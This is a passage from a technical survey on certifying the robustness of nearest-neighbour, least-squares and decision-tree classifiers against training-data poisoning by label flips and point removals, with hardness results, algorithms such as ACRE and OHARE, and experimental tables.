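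Replacing a training point gives the attacker no more power than relabelling one, since either change can move one vote from a to b.

These tests concern one test input. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022) prove in *Training-time Attacks Against K-nearest Neighbors* that computing an optimal insertion attack is NP-hard, even when K = 1 and the attacker inserts a single point. The best position against one test input is obvious, so the difficulty must come from choosing a position that affects many inputs at once. Finding the relabelling that does the most damage to a whole data set also takes a lot of computation with known methods. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives an algorithm that comes within εn of the optimum for n points and runs in time doubly exponential in the number of features and in K/ε.

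### Certificates on image data

Jia and colleagues use the lead in votes to certify predictions against an attacker who may modify, add or remove points in any combination. Each changed point alters the count for any label by at most one, so it reduces the lead by at most two. The prediction a therefore survives

⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1

changes, where t is 1 if a wins ties against b and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding up. Jia and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but it is also the exact answer for their attacker, because relabelling one more point is enough to change the prediction. For an attacker who can only delete, it may be far too cautious. In the example with 103 As it certifies one change, when the rule withstands 101 deletions.

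The formula never certifies more than K/2 changes, even when the neighbours are unanimous, which is why Jia and colleagues set K to 5,000, far above the usual handful. They tested on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The largest budget they could certify was therefore about 4% of MNIST and 5% of CIFAR10. Each CIFAR10 class has 5,000 training images, so a unanimous vote would need every image of one class to be closer to x than any other image. A smaller K classified clean data more accurately, but its certified accuracy (the share of test images whose prediction is both correct and certified) fell faster as the budget grew.

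They also studied a variant in which every training point within a fixed radius of x votes. Deleting a voter brings in no replacement, so the removal test only compares the lead with the budget. With 1,000 poisoned MNIST images, the certified accuracy of this variant was 22.9% higher than that of bagging and 40.8% higher than that of deep partition aggregation, two defences in which many separately trained models vote. Part of the advantage came from certifying several test images jointly. The rest arose because one poisoned point corrupts at most one vote in a neighbour rule, but can corrupt two in partition aggregation and more in bagging, where the training samples overlap.

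The quality of the features matters a great deal, because a large lead requires images of the same class to be close together. In most of their experiments, Jia and colleagues described each image by the directions of its edges. Switching to features from CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text, raised the certified accuracy of the K-neighbour rule on CIFAR10 by 43.0% at 500 poisoned images. This result holds only if nobody had poisoned CLIP's own training data.

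### When the data chooses K

All of this assumes K is fixed in advance, but standard programs tune it on the training set, usually by cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the training set into groups, classifies the points in each group using the other groups, and keeps the value of K that gives the fewest errors.

This example with ten training points shows how a deletion far from x can then make the local test fail. One A lies at distance 1 from x, and three Bs lie on the opposite side of x at distances 2, 2.5 and 3. A hundred units away, five As form a regular pentagon with a B at its centre. The program classifies each point using all the others, with K = 1 and with K = 3, and chooses the K with fewer errors. Ties go to the smaller K. The table shows the error counts.

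| Training points | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 1, centre deleted | K = 3, centre deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four near x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The five corners | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The centre | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On the full data the program picks K = 3 and predicts B. The local test certifies this prediction against one deletion, because if a B near x is removed, the next B replaces it. But the centre of the pentagon is the nearest neighbour of all five corners, so deleting it corrects five validation errors. The program then picks K = 1 and predicts A, so the certificate is wrong.

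The number of validation votes that depend on one point can grow with the number of features. In p dimensions, a point can be the nearest neighbour of 2p others, placed one unit away from it in both directions along each axis, which gives 128 votes with 64 features. The effects of several deletions also don't always add up, because two deletions may each be enough to correct the same error. A verifier therefore can't just pick the deletions with the largest separate effects. Li and colleagues prove neither that the tuned rule has a polynomial-time verifier nor that attacking it is NP-complete, and their tool uses a search instead.

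### Certifying first, then searching

*Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022) handles the tuning step by bounding its outcome. The method works out which validation errors could appear or disappear after k deletions, which gives a range of possible error counts for each candidate K. It then discards the values of K that cannot have the fewest errors. If every remaining K gives x the same label and passes the local removal test, the prediction is robust. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because it may keep values of K that tuning would not select after any actual deletions.

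Their 2023 tool starts with a cruder check that skips cross-validation. If all candidate values of K give x the same label, and that label passes the removal test for each of them, it doesn't matter which K the program would choose. The check usually takes less than a second.

If the check fails, the tool searches for an attack. For each candidate K, it finds the smallest number m of deletions near x that would change the label if the program chose that K. Any successful attack that leads to this K must delete at least m of the K + k nearest points, so the tool skips all the other training sets. It retunes K on each remaining set, recomputing a validation vote only if a deleted point was among the voters. The restriction rules out no training sets when m = 0, which happens when some K already gives a different label, as in the pentagon example. Li and colleagues report that this never happened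 in their experiments. Without a time limit, the procedure is exact.

An experiment on Iris, a set of flower measurements with 135 training points and 15 test inputs, compared the tool with enumeration. For a budget of 2, both methods certified 14 predictions and found an attack on the other one, but enumeration took an average of 3,086 seconds per input and the tool took 5. For a budget of 3, there are 410,176 training sets. With a limit of two hours per input, enumeration settled only one case, while the tool settled 14 in an average of two minutes. On a set of 1,617 handwritten digits, enumeration failed on 179 of 180 inputs even for a budget of 1, because it has to run cross-validation on each of the 1,618 training sets. The tool settled all 180 in about three seconds each.

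The next table gives the results for larger budgets, with a limit of 30 minutes per input. HAR contains smartphone readings of people's movements, and Letter contains images of printed capitals. The last column shows the share that the 2022 method certified.

| Data set | Training points | Budget | Certified | Attack found | Unknown | Seconds per input | Certified, 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
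| Iris | 135 | 3 | 86.6% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 120 | 73.3% |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 | 80.6% |
| HAR | 9,784 | 97 | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 | 71.7% |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 | 5.5% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 | 75.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 150 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 | 36.0% |

The newer tool certified almost the same share of predictions as the old method, except on Iris, where the difference was two test inputs. Its contribution was finding attacks on nearly all the predictions that the old method had left undecided. So the old method's incomplete certificate rarely missed a robust prediction on this data, although nobody could have known that before the search for attacks.

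The low figure for Letter is due more to the data than to the method. Letter has 26 classes with about 730 training points each, so an attacker with a budget of 190 can delete a quarter of a class.

Li and colleagues also ran the vote-lead certificate of Jia and colleagues. It certified no predictions on the first four data sets, 61.9% on MNIST and 10.0% on CIFAR10. The certificate can cover at most K/2 changes, so it can't cover a budget of 97 unless K is at least 194. It also treats K as fixed, so its guarantee is not sound when K is tuned.

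### Records with several possible versions

Sometimes the defender knows which records are doubtful and what their true values might be, as when a missing age has a list of plausible values. The prediction on x is certain if it is the same for every way of filling the gaps. This is the same question as before with a different perturbation set, and the number of training sets again grows exponentially with the number of doubtful records. A thousand such records with two versions each give about 10^301 possible training sets.

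*Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that for two classes and a fixed K this takes time proportional to the total number of versions. The result assumes that the labels are certain and that one record's value doesn't restrict another's. To check whether B can win, the test uses the version closest to x for every record labelled B and the farthest version for every record labelled A. No other choice gives B more votes, so if B loses with these versions, it loses in every possible training set. The method also works when a missing number could lie anywhere in an interval, because only the smallest and largest possible distances matter. It still takes linear time, even though there are then infinitely many possible training sets. The paper uses the test to direct data cleaning, since filling in missing values can't change a prediction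 that is already certain.

Polynomial-time methods also exist for more than two classes and for records whose versions have different labels. The problem can become hard when a constraint links the choices for different records.

Databases often have rules requiring records that agree on certain columns to agree on another column too. When the data breaks such rules, a possible clean version is any subset of the records that satisfies them but would break one if any deleted record were added back. The question is whether all the clean versions give the same prediction.

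For a fixed list of rules, the complexity of verification depends on the rules' left-hand sides, the columns on which records must agree before a rule applies. If the left-hand sides form a chain, with each set of columns contained in the next, verification takes polynomial time. For example, the rules "a country has one currency" and "a city within a country has one mayor" form a chain, because the first rule's left-hand side is country and the second's is country and city. Verification also takes polynomial time for any list that is logically equivalent to a chain. For every other list, verification with Euclidean distance is coNP-complete, even with two classes and K = 1.

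A chain is easy because records from different countries never conflict, so the verifier can treat each country as a separate problem. It tries each possible distance to the last of the K neighbours. For each country and each number i from 0 to K, it computes the largest lead the rival can have when exactly i of that country's surviving records lie within that distance. It then combines the countries so that the values of i add up to K. Within a country, it picks a currency and repeats the process for the cities. There are only as many distances to try as there are records, so the total work stays polynomial.

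In the rules "an employee has one badge" and "a badge belongs to one employee", neither left-hand side contains the other. If the data pairs Ann with badge 7, a clean version can leave out that record only if it contains a conflicting one, such as Ann with badge 8 or Bob with badge 7. But keeping Bob with badge 7 rules out every other badge for Bob, which affects other employees, and so on through the table.

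For a hard instance, suppose K = 1 and all the white records are closer to x than any black one. The prediction is black only if a clean version leaves out every white record. To do that, it must contain a conflicting black record for each white one, and these black records must not conflict with each other. Deciding whether such black records exist is as hard as a restricted, NP-complete form of 3-SAT, so deciding whether any clean version changes the prediction is also NP-complete.

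A removal budget also links the attacker's choices, since each deletion leaves fewer for the rest of the data. But this link depends only on the total number of deletions, which the verifier can track with a single count, whereas the badge rules create conflicts between particular pairs of records.

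## Least squares: changed labels are easy, removed points are not

A nearest-neighbour prediction depends on a few points close to the test input, but with least squares every training point can affect every prediction. Sorting is still enough to verify robustness to label changes, because the prediction is linear in the labels. Robustness to removals is much harder to verify, because deleting one point changes how much every other point's label contributes to the prediction.

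Least squares fits a linear model by choosing the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and the labels. The labels are usually numbers, such as prices. If there are two classes, one can code them as +1 and −1 and use the sign of the output as the prediction.

### Changed labels

Let X be the matrix with one row of features for each of the n training points, and let y be the list of their labels. When XᵀX is invertible, the coefficients are

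β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and the output for a test input x is

x·β = z·y, where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The output is therefore a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights z depend only on the features. An attacker who changes labels can't alter the weights, so the effect of changing one label doesn't depend on which other labels change.

Suppose a model with no intercept is trained on three points with a single feature, equal to 1, 2 and 3, and the test input is 2. Then XᵀX = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the labels' weights in the output are 2/14, 4/14 and 6/14. If the attacker can move any label up or down by 1, one change moves the output by at most 6/14 and two changes by at most 10/14. For classification, suppose the labels are −1, +1 and +1. The output is 8/14, so the prediction is +1. Flipping the third label lowers the output by 12/14 to −4/14, so the breaking number is 1.

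*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) turns this into a general method. Each label can have its own range of possible values, and the defender can declare some labels trustworthy. For each remaining label, the method multiplies the point's weight by the largest label change that pushes the output in the chosen direction, then applies the k changes with the largest effects. Doing this in each direction gives the two ends of an interval. The paper proves that the interval contains every output the attacker can produce and that both ends are attainable, so the method is exact. Applying the changes from largest effect to smallest until the prediction changes gives the breaking number.

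This doesn't conflict with the hardness theorem for linear classifiers, which isn't about any particular learner.

The argument also covers ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to make the fit more stable, as long as the penalty strength is fixed. Tuning the penalty on labels the attacker can change causes the same problem as tuning K in nearest-neighbour rules.

Meyer and colleagues applied the method to three classification tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Income), whether a lender approved a mortgage (LAR), and whether a handwritten digit is a 1 or a 7 (MNIST 1/7). The table shows the percentage of test predictions that are robust when the attacker can flip a given share of the training labels.

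| Data set | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAR | 93.9 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 0.4 |
| Income | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| MNIST 1/7 | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 13.1 |

The method is exact, so these figures are the true shares of robust predictions. For the other 49.3% of Income predictions at a budget of 1%, the method finds a set of label flips that changes the prediction. It checked 100 Income predictions in 2.5 seconds, while a general-purpose solver took 499 seconds to check the same number.

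The weights are different for each test input, so the exact method has to repeat its work for every prediction. A faster version sorts once per coefficient to find the range of values it can take, then combines these ranges for any test input. For 10,000 Income predictions, this cut the time from 384 seconds to 31. The faster version is sound but incomplete, because the label changes that push one coefficient to its limit usually don't push the others to theirs. With 1% of labels in doubt, it could still certify 90% of MNIST predictions and over 60% of Income predictions, using ridge penalties that slightly reduced accuracy. With 2% in doubt, it sometimes certified none even when 80% of the predictions were robust.

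### Removed points affect each other

Deleting a point removes a row of X, which changes (XᵀX)⁻¹ and therefore the weight of every remaining label. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give a formula for the total effect. Let N = XᵀX, let S be the set of deleted points, and let X_S and y_S be their features and labels. Then the output for x changes by

xᵀN⁻¹X_Sᵀ (I − X_S N⁻¹X_Sᵀ)⁻¹ (X_S β − y_S).

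The last factor contains the original model's errors on the deleted points. The middle factor makes the effect of deleting one point depend on which others are deleted. The diagonal entries of X_S N⁻¹X_Sᵀ are the leverages h_ii, which measure how much the label of point i affects the model's output at that point. The other entries are the cross-leverages h_ij, which measure how much the label of point j affects the output at point i.

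For a single deletion the middle factor is just 1/(1 − h_ii). Write A_i for the resulting change in the output and r_i for the model's output at point i minus its label. If the attacker deletes both i and j, the change is

[(1 − h_ii)(1 − h_jj)(A_i + A_j) + h_ij xᵀN⁻¹(x_i r_j + x_j r_i)] / [(1 − h_ii)(1 − h_jj) − h_ij²].

If h_ij is zero, this reduces to A_i + A_j. If all the cross-leverages were zero, a verifier could sort the individual effects as it does for labels, but this never happens in a useful training set. The matrix of leverages, XN⁻¹Xᵀ, is a projection, and a projection with only zeros off the diagonal has only zeros and ones on the diagonal. Every point would then either have all its features equal to zero or be the only point that determines some coefficient.

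The interaction can be very strong. Suppose a training set contains the point (10, 10) twice and the point (1, −1) five times, with the feature listed first and the label second. The slope of the least-squares line through the origin is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x².

| Deleted | Sum of xy | Sum of x² | Slope | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 195 | 205 | 0.951 | – |
| One copy of (10, 10) | 95 | 105 | 0.905 | −0.046 |
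| Both copies of (10, 10) | −5 | 5 | −1 | −1.951 |

Deleting both copies has 42 times the effect of deleting one, because a single remaining copy keeps the line close to where it was. Hu and colleagues show that deleting c identical copies of a point with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one. This ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. In the example, h is 100/205.

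Deleting two points together can also raise the output less than deleting just one of them, even when each deletion alone raises it. This can't happen with a single feature and no intercept. In that case, deleting a point lowers the slope only if the point's ratio y/x is above the current slope, and the ratio is still above it after other deletions lower the slope.

With one feature and no intercept, the breaking number is easy to find, even though the effects of separate deletions on the slope can't be added. The slope is below a threshold t exactly when the sum of x(y − tx) over the surviving points is negative. Each term depends on only one point, so the verifier can delete the points with the largest terms first. In the example, the threshold for a negative slope is t = 0, so the terms are 100, 100 and five copies of −1, which sum to 195. One deletion leaves 95 and two leave −5, so the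 breaking number is 2. This works because the verifier only has to check whether the slope crosses a threshold.

With more features, removing a point also changes the other coefficients, and the terms change with them. Many programs therefore search for an attack without guaranteeing that they will find the smallest one. The simplest ones add up estimates of the points' individual effects. The usual estimate leaves out the factor 1/(1 − h_ii), and in the example it gives 0.048 for the effect of deleting both large points, when the true effect is 1.951. A greedy search deletes the point with the largest effect, refits the model and repeats. In the example, it finds both points.

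*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared several such methods on cases where deleting less than 1% of the data reverses the sign of a coefficient. The greedy search was the only one to pass every test. But it can fail badly on other data, especially when a group of points has a large joint effect and the model already fits all of them well. Deleting any one of them then has little effect, so the search deletes other points instead.

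### Why several features make removal hard

*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) studies how many training points must be deleted to bring one coefficient to zero. Each coefficient equals the model's prediction for an input with a 1 in that coefficient's position and 0 elsewhere.

They translate the Maximum Feasible Subsystem problem into this question. That problem is to find the largest number of equations that can hold at once in a list of linear equations that may contradict each other. Each equation v·λ = c becomes a training point with features (c, v) and label c. A model with a coefficient of 1 on the first feature and 0 on all the others fits every point perfectly, because the first feature equals the label. A model whose first coefficient is 0 fits a point perfectly only if its remaining coefficients λ satisfy the corresponding equation.

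Take the equations λ = 1, λ = 1 and λ = 2.

| Equation | Features | Label | Output with coefficients (1, 0) | Output with coefficients (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Only (1, 0) fits all three points perfectly. After deleting the third point, (0, 1) also fits perfectly, so one deletion lets the first coefficient become zero. In general, the smallest number of deletions needed is the number of equations minus the largest number that can be satisfied at once.

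The paper defines removal fractionally, so an attacker could delete 0.4 of a point by lowering its weight in the sum of squares to 0.6. In the hardness reduction, some model always fits all the points perfectly, so any best fit must also be perfect on every point with a positive weight, however small. Lowering a weight therefore gains the attacker nothing unless it reaches zero, and the hardness result also holds when only whole points can be removed.

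This result differs from the verification of an actual learner in one way. After the deletion in the example, many models fit the data equally well, and the reduction counts the attack as successful if any of them has a first coefficient of zero. A deterministic learner returns only one of these models. A common rule is to return the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, which here are (1/2, 1/2), so the first coefficient falls from 1 to 1/2 but doesn't reach zero. The reduction still works for this learner if we ask instead whether the first coefficient falls below 1. The coefficient falls below 1 exactly when some perfect fit has a first coefficient other than 1, which is possible only when the surviving equations have a common solution.

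Moitra and Rohatgi conclude from a known bound for Maximum Feasible Subsystem that, if ETH is true, no exact method for n points and d features runs in time n^(o(d)). The exponent would have to grow at least in proportion to the number of features.

However, a different choice of equations gives a similar bound without ETH. The d-SUM problem asks whether some d of n given numbers add up to zero. For d = 3, turn each number a into a training point with features a³, a and 1 and the label a³. The first coefficient can become zero on a set of surviving points only if they all satisfy

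a³ = λ₁a + λ₂

for the same λ₁ and λ₂. The surviving numbers are then roots of the cubic t³ − λ₁t − λ₂. This cubic has no t² term, so if it has three different roots, they add up to zero. Conversely, any three different numbers that add up to zero are the roots of such a cubic. For example, −3, 1 and 2 are the roots of t³ − 7t + 6. So an attack that leaves three points exists exactly when three of the numbers add up to zero. For larger d, the features are a^d and all the powers from a^(d−2) down to 1.

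When d can grow with the input, d-SUM is a form of subset sum, so exact verification is NP-hard regardless of ETH. For fixed d, the k-SUM hypothesis implies that d-SUM takes about n^⌈d/2⌉ time. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the case d = 3 in October with a method that takes n^1.9992 time. That method doesn't speed up satisfiability, so it doesn't affect ETH, which a separate result refuted. A month later, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) refuted the hypothesis for every odd d. The hypothesis still stands for even d, and if it is true there, no exact method for least squares runs in n^(o(d)) time.

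The attacks in this reduction delete all but d of the points, but the reduction also works when the budget is a smaller, more realistic share of the data. The training set can include any number of extra points whose features and label are all zero. Every model fits these points perfectly, so they reduce the budget's share of the data without changing the answer.

### An exact method for a fixed number of features

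Moitra and Rohatgi also give an exact algorithm for fractional removal that takes time n^(O(d³)), which is polynomial when d is fixed. It starts from the condition for a least-squares fit. Suppose the first coefficient is zero, the others are λ, and e_i(λ) is the resulting error on point i. The model is a best fit for weights w_i between 0 and 1 exactly when

Σ w_i e_i(λ) X_i = 0,

where X_i contains the features of point i. If λ were known, this would be a set of linear equations in the weights, and linear programming would find the solution that deletes the least. With a single feature there is no λ to find, which is why sorting was enough in that case.

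With several features, λ can take infinitely many values, and there are also n unknown weights. The algorithm eliminates the weights as follows. By a standard theorem on convex sets, suitable weights exist for a given λ exactly when, for every direction u, some weights within the budget satisfy

Σ w_i e_i(λ)(X_i·u) ≥ 0.

For fixed λ and u, this is again a sorting problem. The best choice is to keep the points with the largest terms, so the weights depend only on the order of the n terms. Although n terms have n! possible orders, at most n^(O(d)) can occur, because λ and u together contain only 2d − 1 numbers and each comparison between two terms is a quadratic inequality in those numbers. The algorithm lists them all. This leaves a statement about 2d − 1 real numbers and a finite list of polynomial inequalities, and Renegar's general method can decide whether it is true.

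The algorithm shows that the difficulty comes from the number of features, but it is far too slow to use. Even if the exponent were exactly d³, a dataset with 1,000 points and two features would take about 10^24 steps.

It is also exact only for fractional removal. An attacker who can delete parts of points can also delete whole points, so a certificate against fractional removal is also valid against whole-point removal. A certificate against whole-point removal may not hold for fractional removal, because the best fractional attack can include up to d + 1 partly deleted points, and deleting these completely may move the coefficient away from zero.

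Two faster algorithms in the same paper give approximate answers. The first divides the possible values of λ into about n^d regions. Within each region, most errors keep their sign and stay nearly constant, so linear programming gives a good approximation. The approximation can fail for points with tiny errors, because a small change in λ can multiply such an error many times over. The algorithm therefore assumes anti-concentration, meaning that for any choice of coefficients, at most εn points have errors below a certain small size. Under this assumption, it finds the size of the smallest fractional attack to within 12εn + 1 points, with high probability, in time roughly n^d times a fixed power of n. The second algorithm solves a linear program for each of a finite selection of values of λ. It always gives an upper bound, which under a stronger assumption is at most 3εn + 1 too high.

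For their experiments, Moitra and Rohatgi modified both algorithms so that, on any data, the first gives a valid lower bound and the second a valid upper bound. They ran the algorithms on the Boston Housing data, which describes 506 districts, fitting house values to each of the 156 ordered pairs of features. The two bounds were within a factor of two of each other for 116 pairs. For some pairs, fewer than 10 deletions bring the first coefficient to zero, while others require deleting more than half the data.

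A greedy search can delete far more points than necessary. In one of these regressions, whose features were the share of land zoned for large lots and the crime rate, it deleted 90% of the districts before the zoning coefficient reached zero, although deleting 27% was enough. That 27% consisted of all the districts with any such zoning, and they all had very low crime rates. The lower bound was 8%, so the true minimum is known only to lie between 8% and 27% of the data.

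### Valid bounds in roughly quadratic time

The methods above become impractical beyond a few features. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) avoids the exponential dependence on the number of features by giving up exactness. Its algorithm, ACRE, computes upper and lower bounds, for every budget k, on how far k deletions can move a coefficient or a prediction. The bounds are valid for every dataset. If the upper bound is smaller than the prediction's distance to the decision threshold, the prediction is robust to k deletions.

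ACRE first rescales the features so that XᵀX is the identity matrix. Let R_i be the label of point i minus the original model's output, and let e be the direction of interest, which is a test input or a single coefficient. The effect of deleting a set T has two parts. The first part is the sum of R_i(X_i·e) over the points in T. Each point contributes a fixed amount, so sorting gives the largest possible total. The second part is a correction for the change in XᵀX, and it contains all the interactions between deletions. ACRE doesn't try to find the set with the largest correction, but shows that the correction is at most

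BC/(1 − A).

Here A limits how close the deletions can bring XᵀX to being non-invertible, B limits the combined size of the deleted errors, and C limits how much the deletions disturb the direction e. If A reaches 1, there is no usable bound.

Each of these three quantities bounds the maximum length of a sum of k vectors from a given list. Finding this maximum exactly is hard because the choice of one vector affects which others are best. The square of the length is the sum of the inner products between all pairs of chosen vectors. ACRE makes a table of all the inner products, adds up the k largest entries in each row, and then adds up the k largest row totals. Because the largest entries in different rows can come from different sets of k vectors, the result can be too large, but it is never too small. The calculation takes time proportional to n²d + n² log n.

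On the example with two copies of (10, 10), ACRE gives these bounds for the largest fall in the slope.

| Deletions | First part | Bound on the correction | Upper bound | Largest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0238 | 0.0227 | 0.0465 | 0.0465 |
| 2 | 0.0476 | 1.9036 | 1.9512 | 1.9512 |

The original slope is 0.951, so ACRE certifies that it stays positive after one deletion but not after two, which is correct. The bounds are exact here because there is only one feature and the same two points give the largest value of A, B and C. With more features, different sets of points usually maximise the three quantities, so the upper bound exceeds the true maximum.

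Categories cause a more serious problem. Programs usually represent a category, such as a country, with a feature that is 1 for its points and 0 for all others. Deleting every point from one country makes its feature zero everywhere, so XᵀX is no longer invertible. ACRE therefore gives no usable bound once the budget reaches the size of the smallest category, even if the coefficient of interest would hardly move.

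A second algorithm, OHARE, handles one set of categories by subtracting each category's average from the other features and the labels. Least squares on the adjusted data gives the same coefficients for these other features. Deleting points also changes the averages, and OHARE bounds this additional effect separately for each category. It then uses dynamic programming to find the worst way to divide the k deletions among the categories.

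Rubinstein and Hopkins tested OHARE on 14 regressions from three published studies, asking how many deletions would reverse the sign of a coefficient. The table shows seven of the regressions, with lower bounds from OHARE and upper bounds from a greedy search.

| Regression | Points | Features | Lower bound on breaking number | Upper bound | Time for OHARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightlights | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 | 25 s |
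| Cash Transfer, non-poor, period 8 | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 6 s |
| Cash Transfer, non-poor, period 9 | 3,769 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 4 s |
| Cash Transfer, poor, period 8 | 10,781 | 18 | 119 | 224 | 50 s |
| Cash Transfer, poor, period 10 | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 | 29 s |
| Oregon, general health | 23,361 | 18 | 77 | 257 | 9 min 5 s |
| Oregon, days in good health | 21,881 | 18 | 21 | 72 | 7 min 39 s |

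In the second row the bounds coincide, so the breaking number is exactly 5, although neither method is exact. In all 14 regressions the upper bound is less than four times the lower bound. Earlier methods gave no useful lower bounds for data with four or more features. The certified budgets are small shares of the data (for example, 0.7% for Nightlights), but the attacks show that the true breaking numbers are also small.

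Memory limits the size of the data more than time does, because the algorithm stores several tables with n² entries. The Oregon regressions needed between 34 and 52 GiB.

### When the bounds are tight

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that ACRE's upper and lower bounds nearly coincide on well-behaved data. The theorem assumes that the points are independent draws from one distribution, that extreme feature values are exponentially rare, and that the labels follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. Apart from logarithmic factors, the relative gap between the bounds is then at most about

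(d + k√d)/n,

as long as k is below roughly the smaller of n/√d and n²/d². With 10,000 points, 18 features and 100 deletions, this expression is about 4%. The corresponding theorem for OHARE also requires that no category be too small or contain nearly half the data, and its gap shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(log n). These assumptions affect only how close the bounds are. A user who doesn't know whether they hold can still rely on the certificate.

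The theorem leaves open whether ACRE's bounds widen at larger budgets because least squares becomes fragile or because the method loses precision. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, study the behaviour of least squares itself. They prove that for independent data with few extreme values, the largest change in the coefficients after any k deletions is, with high probability, at most a constant multiplied by

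(k/n) log(en/k) + (1/n)√(kd log(en/k)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The constant depends on the distribution of the data. The labels don't have to follow a linear model. When k is a vanishing share of n, the change tends to zero, even if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of points (up to some fixed fraction of n).

Least squares is therefore stable whenever d + k is much smaller than n, while the theorem for ACRE requires d + k√d to be much smaller than n. When only the first condition holds, the coefficients may barely move even though ACRE's upper bound is large. In simulations with 1,000 points and one feature, ACRE's upper bound was at most 1.3 times a theoretical lower limit on the largest change when up to 5% of the points were deleted. With 200 features, the upper bound became so loose once about 3% of the points were deleted that Azar and colleagues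 left it off their graph.

They also show that this stability ends when k is a fixed share of n. Under a linear model with normally distributed features, an attacker who can delete a fixed percentage of the points can move a coefficient by an amount that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The attacker deletes the points with the most extreme product of noise and feature, and a larger dataset has more such points. Whether the move changes a prediction depends on how far the original output is from the threshold.

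This theory can't replace a certificate for a particular training set, because it holds with high probability over random data, includes constants that the general theorem doesn't specify, and makes assumptions that tampered data may violate. It is more useful as a diagnostic, since the data probably violates one of the assumptions if a few deletions change a coefficient a lot.

In the Cash Transfer regression with a breaking number of 5, for example, the labels are household consumption figures with a mean of 219 and a standard deviation of 172, but the five points in the attack have a mean label of 2,018. In the Nightlights data, the points that the attack deletes come from only a few countries and years, so they aren't independent.

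A learner that gives less weight to extreme errors may therefore be harder to attack. Azar and colleagues refitted the Cash Transfer data with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. The smallest attack found by greedy search rose from 21 deletions to 124 for non-poor households in period 9, and from 224 to 570 for poor households in period 8. The regression that was fragile at 5 deletions remained so. The Huber figures are upper bounds, and ACRE and OHARE can't show whether smaller attacks exist because they apply only to least squares.

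## Decision trees: bounding all the possible trees at once

A decision tree labels x by a majority vote within one group of training points. The training data also determines which points form that group, and removing a few points can move x into a different one, so verifying the tree takes more than counting neighbours.

### Greedy learning

A decision tree classifies x using a series of yes/no questions about its features, such as "is the first feature at most 10?". The answers lead x from the top of the tree to a leaf, and the prediction is the most common label among the training points that reach the same leaf. Standard programs build the tree greedily. They pick the question that best separates the labels, split the training points by their answers, and repeat on each part until it contains only one label or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

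Many programs use Gini impurity to compare questions. If a share p_i of a group has label i, the group's impurity is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over the labels, which is zero when all the labels agree. To score a split, the program multiplies the size of each part by its impurity and adds the two results. It chooses the question with the lowest score. With two classes, a part with w white and b black points contributes 2wb/(w + b) to the score.

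Drews and colleagues use an example with thirteen points and a single feature, whose values are the integers 0 to 4 and 7 to 14. The points at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black and the other seven are white. Splitting at "≤ 10" puts seven white and two black points on one side and four black points on the other, for a score of 28/9, or about 3.11. The next-best split, "≤ 11", scores 4.2 (the paper prints 3.2). A tree of depth 1 therefore splits at "≤ 10" and predicts white for the input 5.

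### What a verifier can use

Because x follows a single path, a verifier can ignore every branch that x doesn't enter. Drews and colleagues rewrite the learner to build only this path. The rewritten learner chooses a split, discards the training points on the other side from x, and continues with the rest.

The choice of split depends only on label counts. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) uses this fact in an attack that flips labels. However large the training set, flipping one label can affect a given split in only four ways, because only the point's label and its side of the split matter. In the paper's example, a single flip changes a split's information gain, an alternative to the Gini score, from 0.16 to 0.05, 0.07, 0.31 or 0.44.

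Identical points are also interchangeable. Suppose the learner can ask only p questions, all fixed in advance. Then two points with the same answers and the same label have the same effect, and with two classes there are at most 2^(p+1) kinds of point. A verifier only has to try each way of dividing up to k removals among the kinds, and there are at most

C(k + 2^(p+1), k)

of these. For fixed p, this is a polynomial in k. With three questions and a budget of 10, it comes to about 5.3 million retrainings, compared with 10^23 for 1,000 points that are all different. With ten questions there are 2,048 possible kinds, so 1,000 points could all be of different kinds and the method might save nothing. It is hopeless for black-and-white images with 784 pixels, where each pixel is a question.

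### How removals interact

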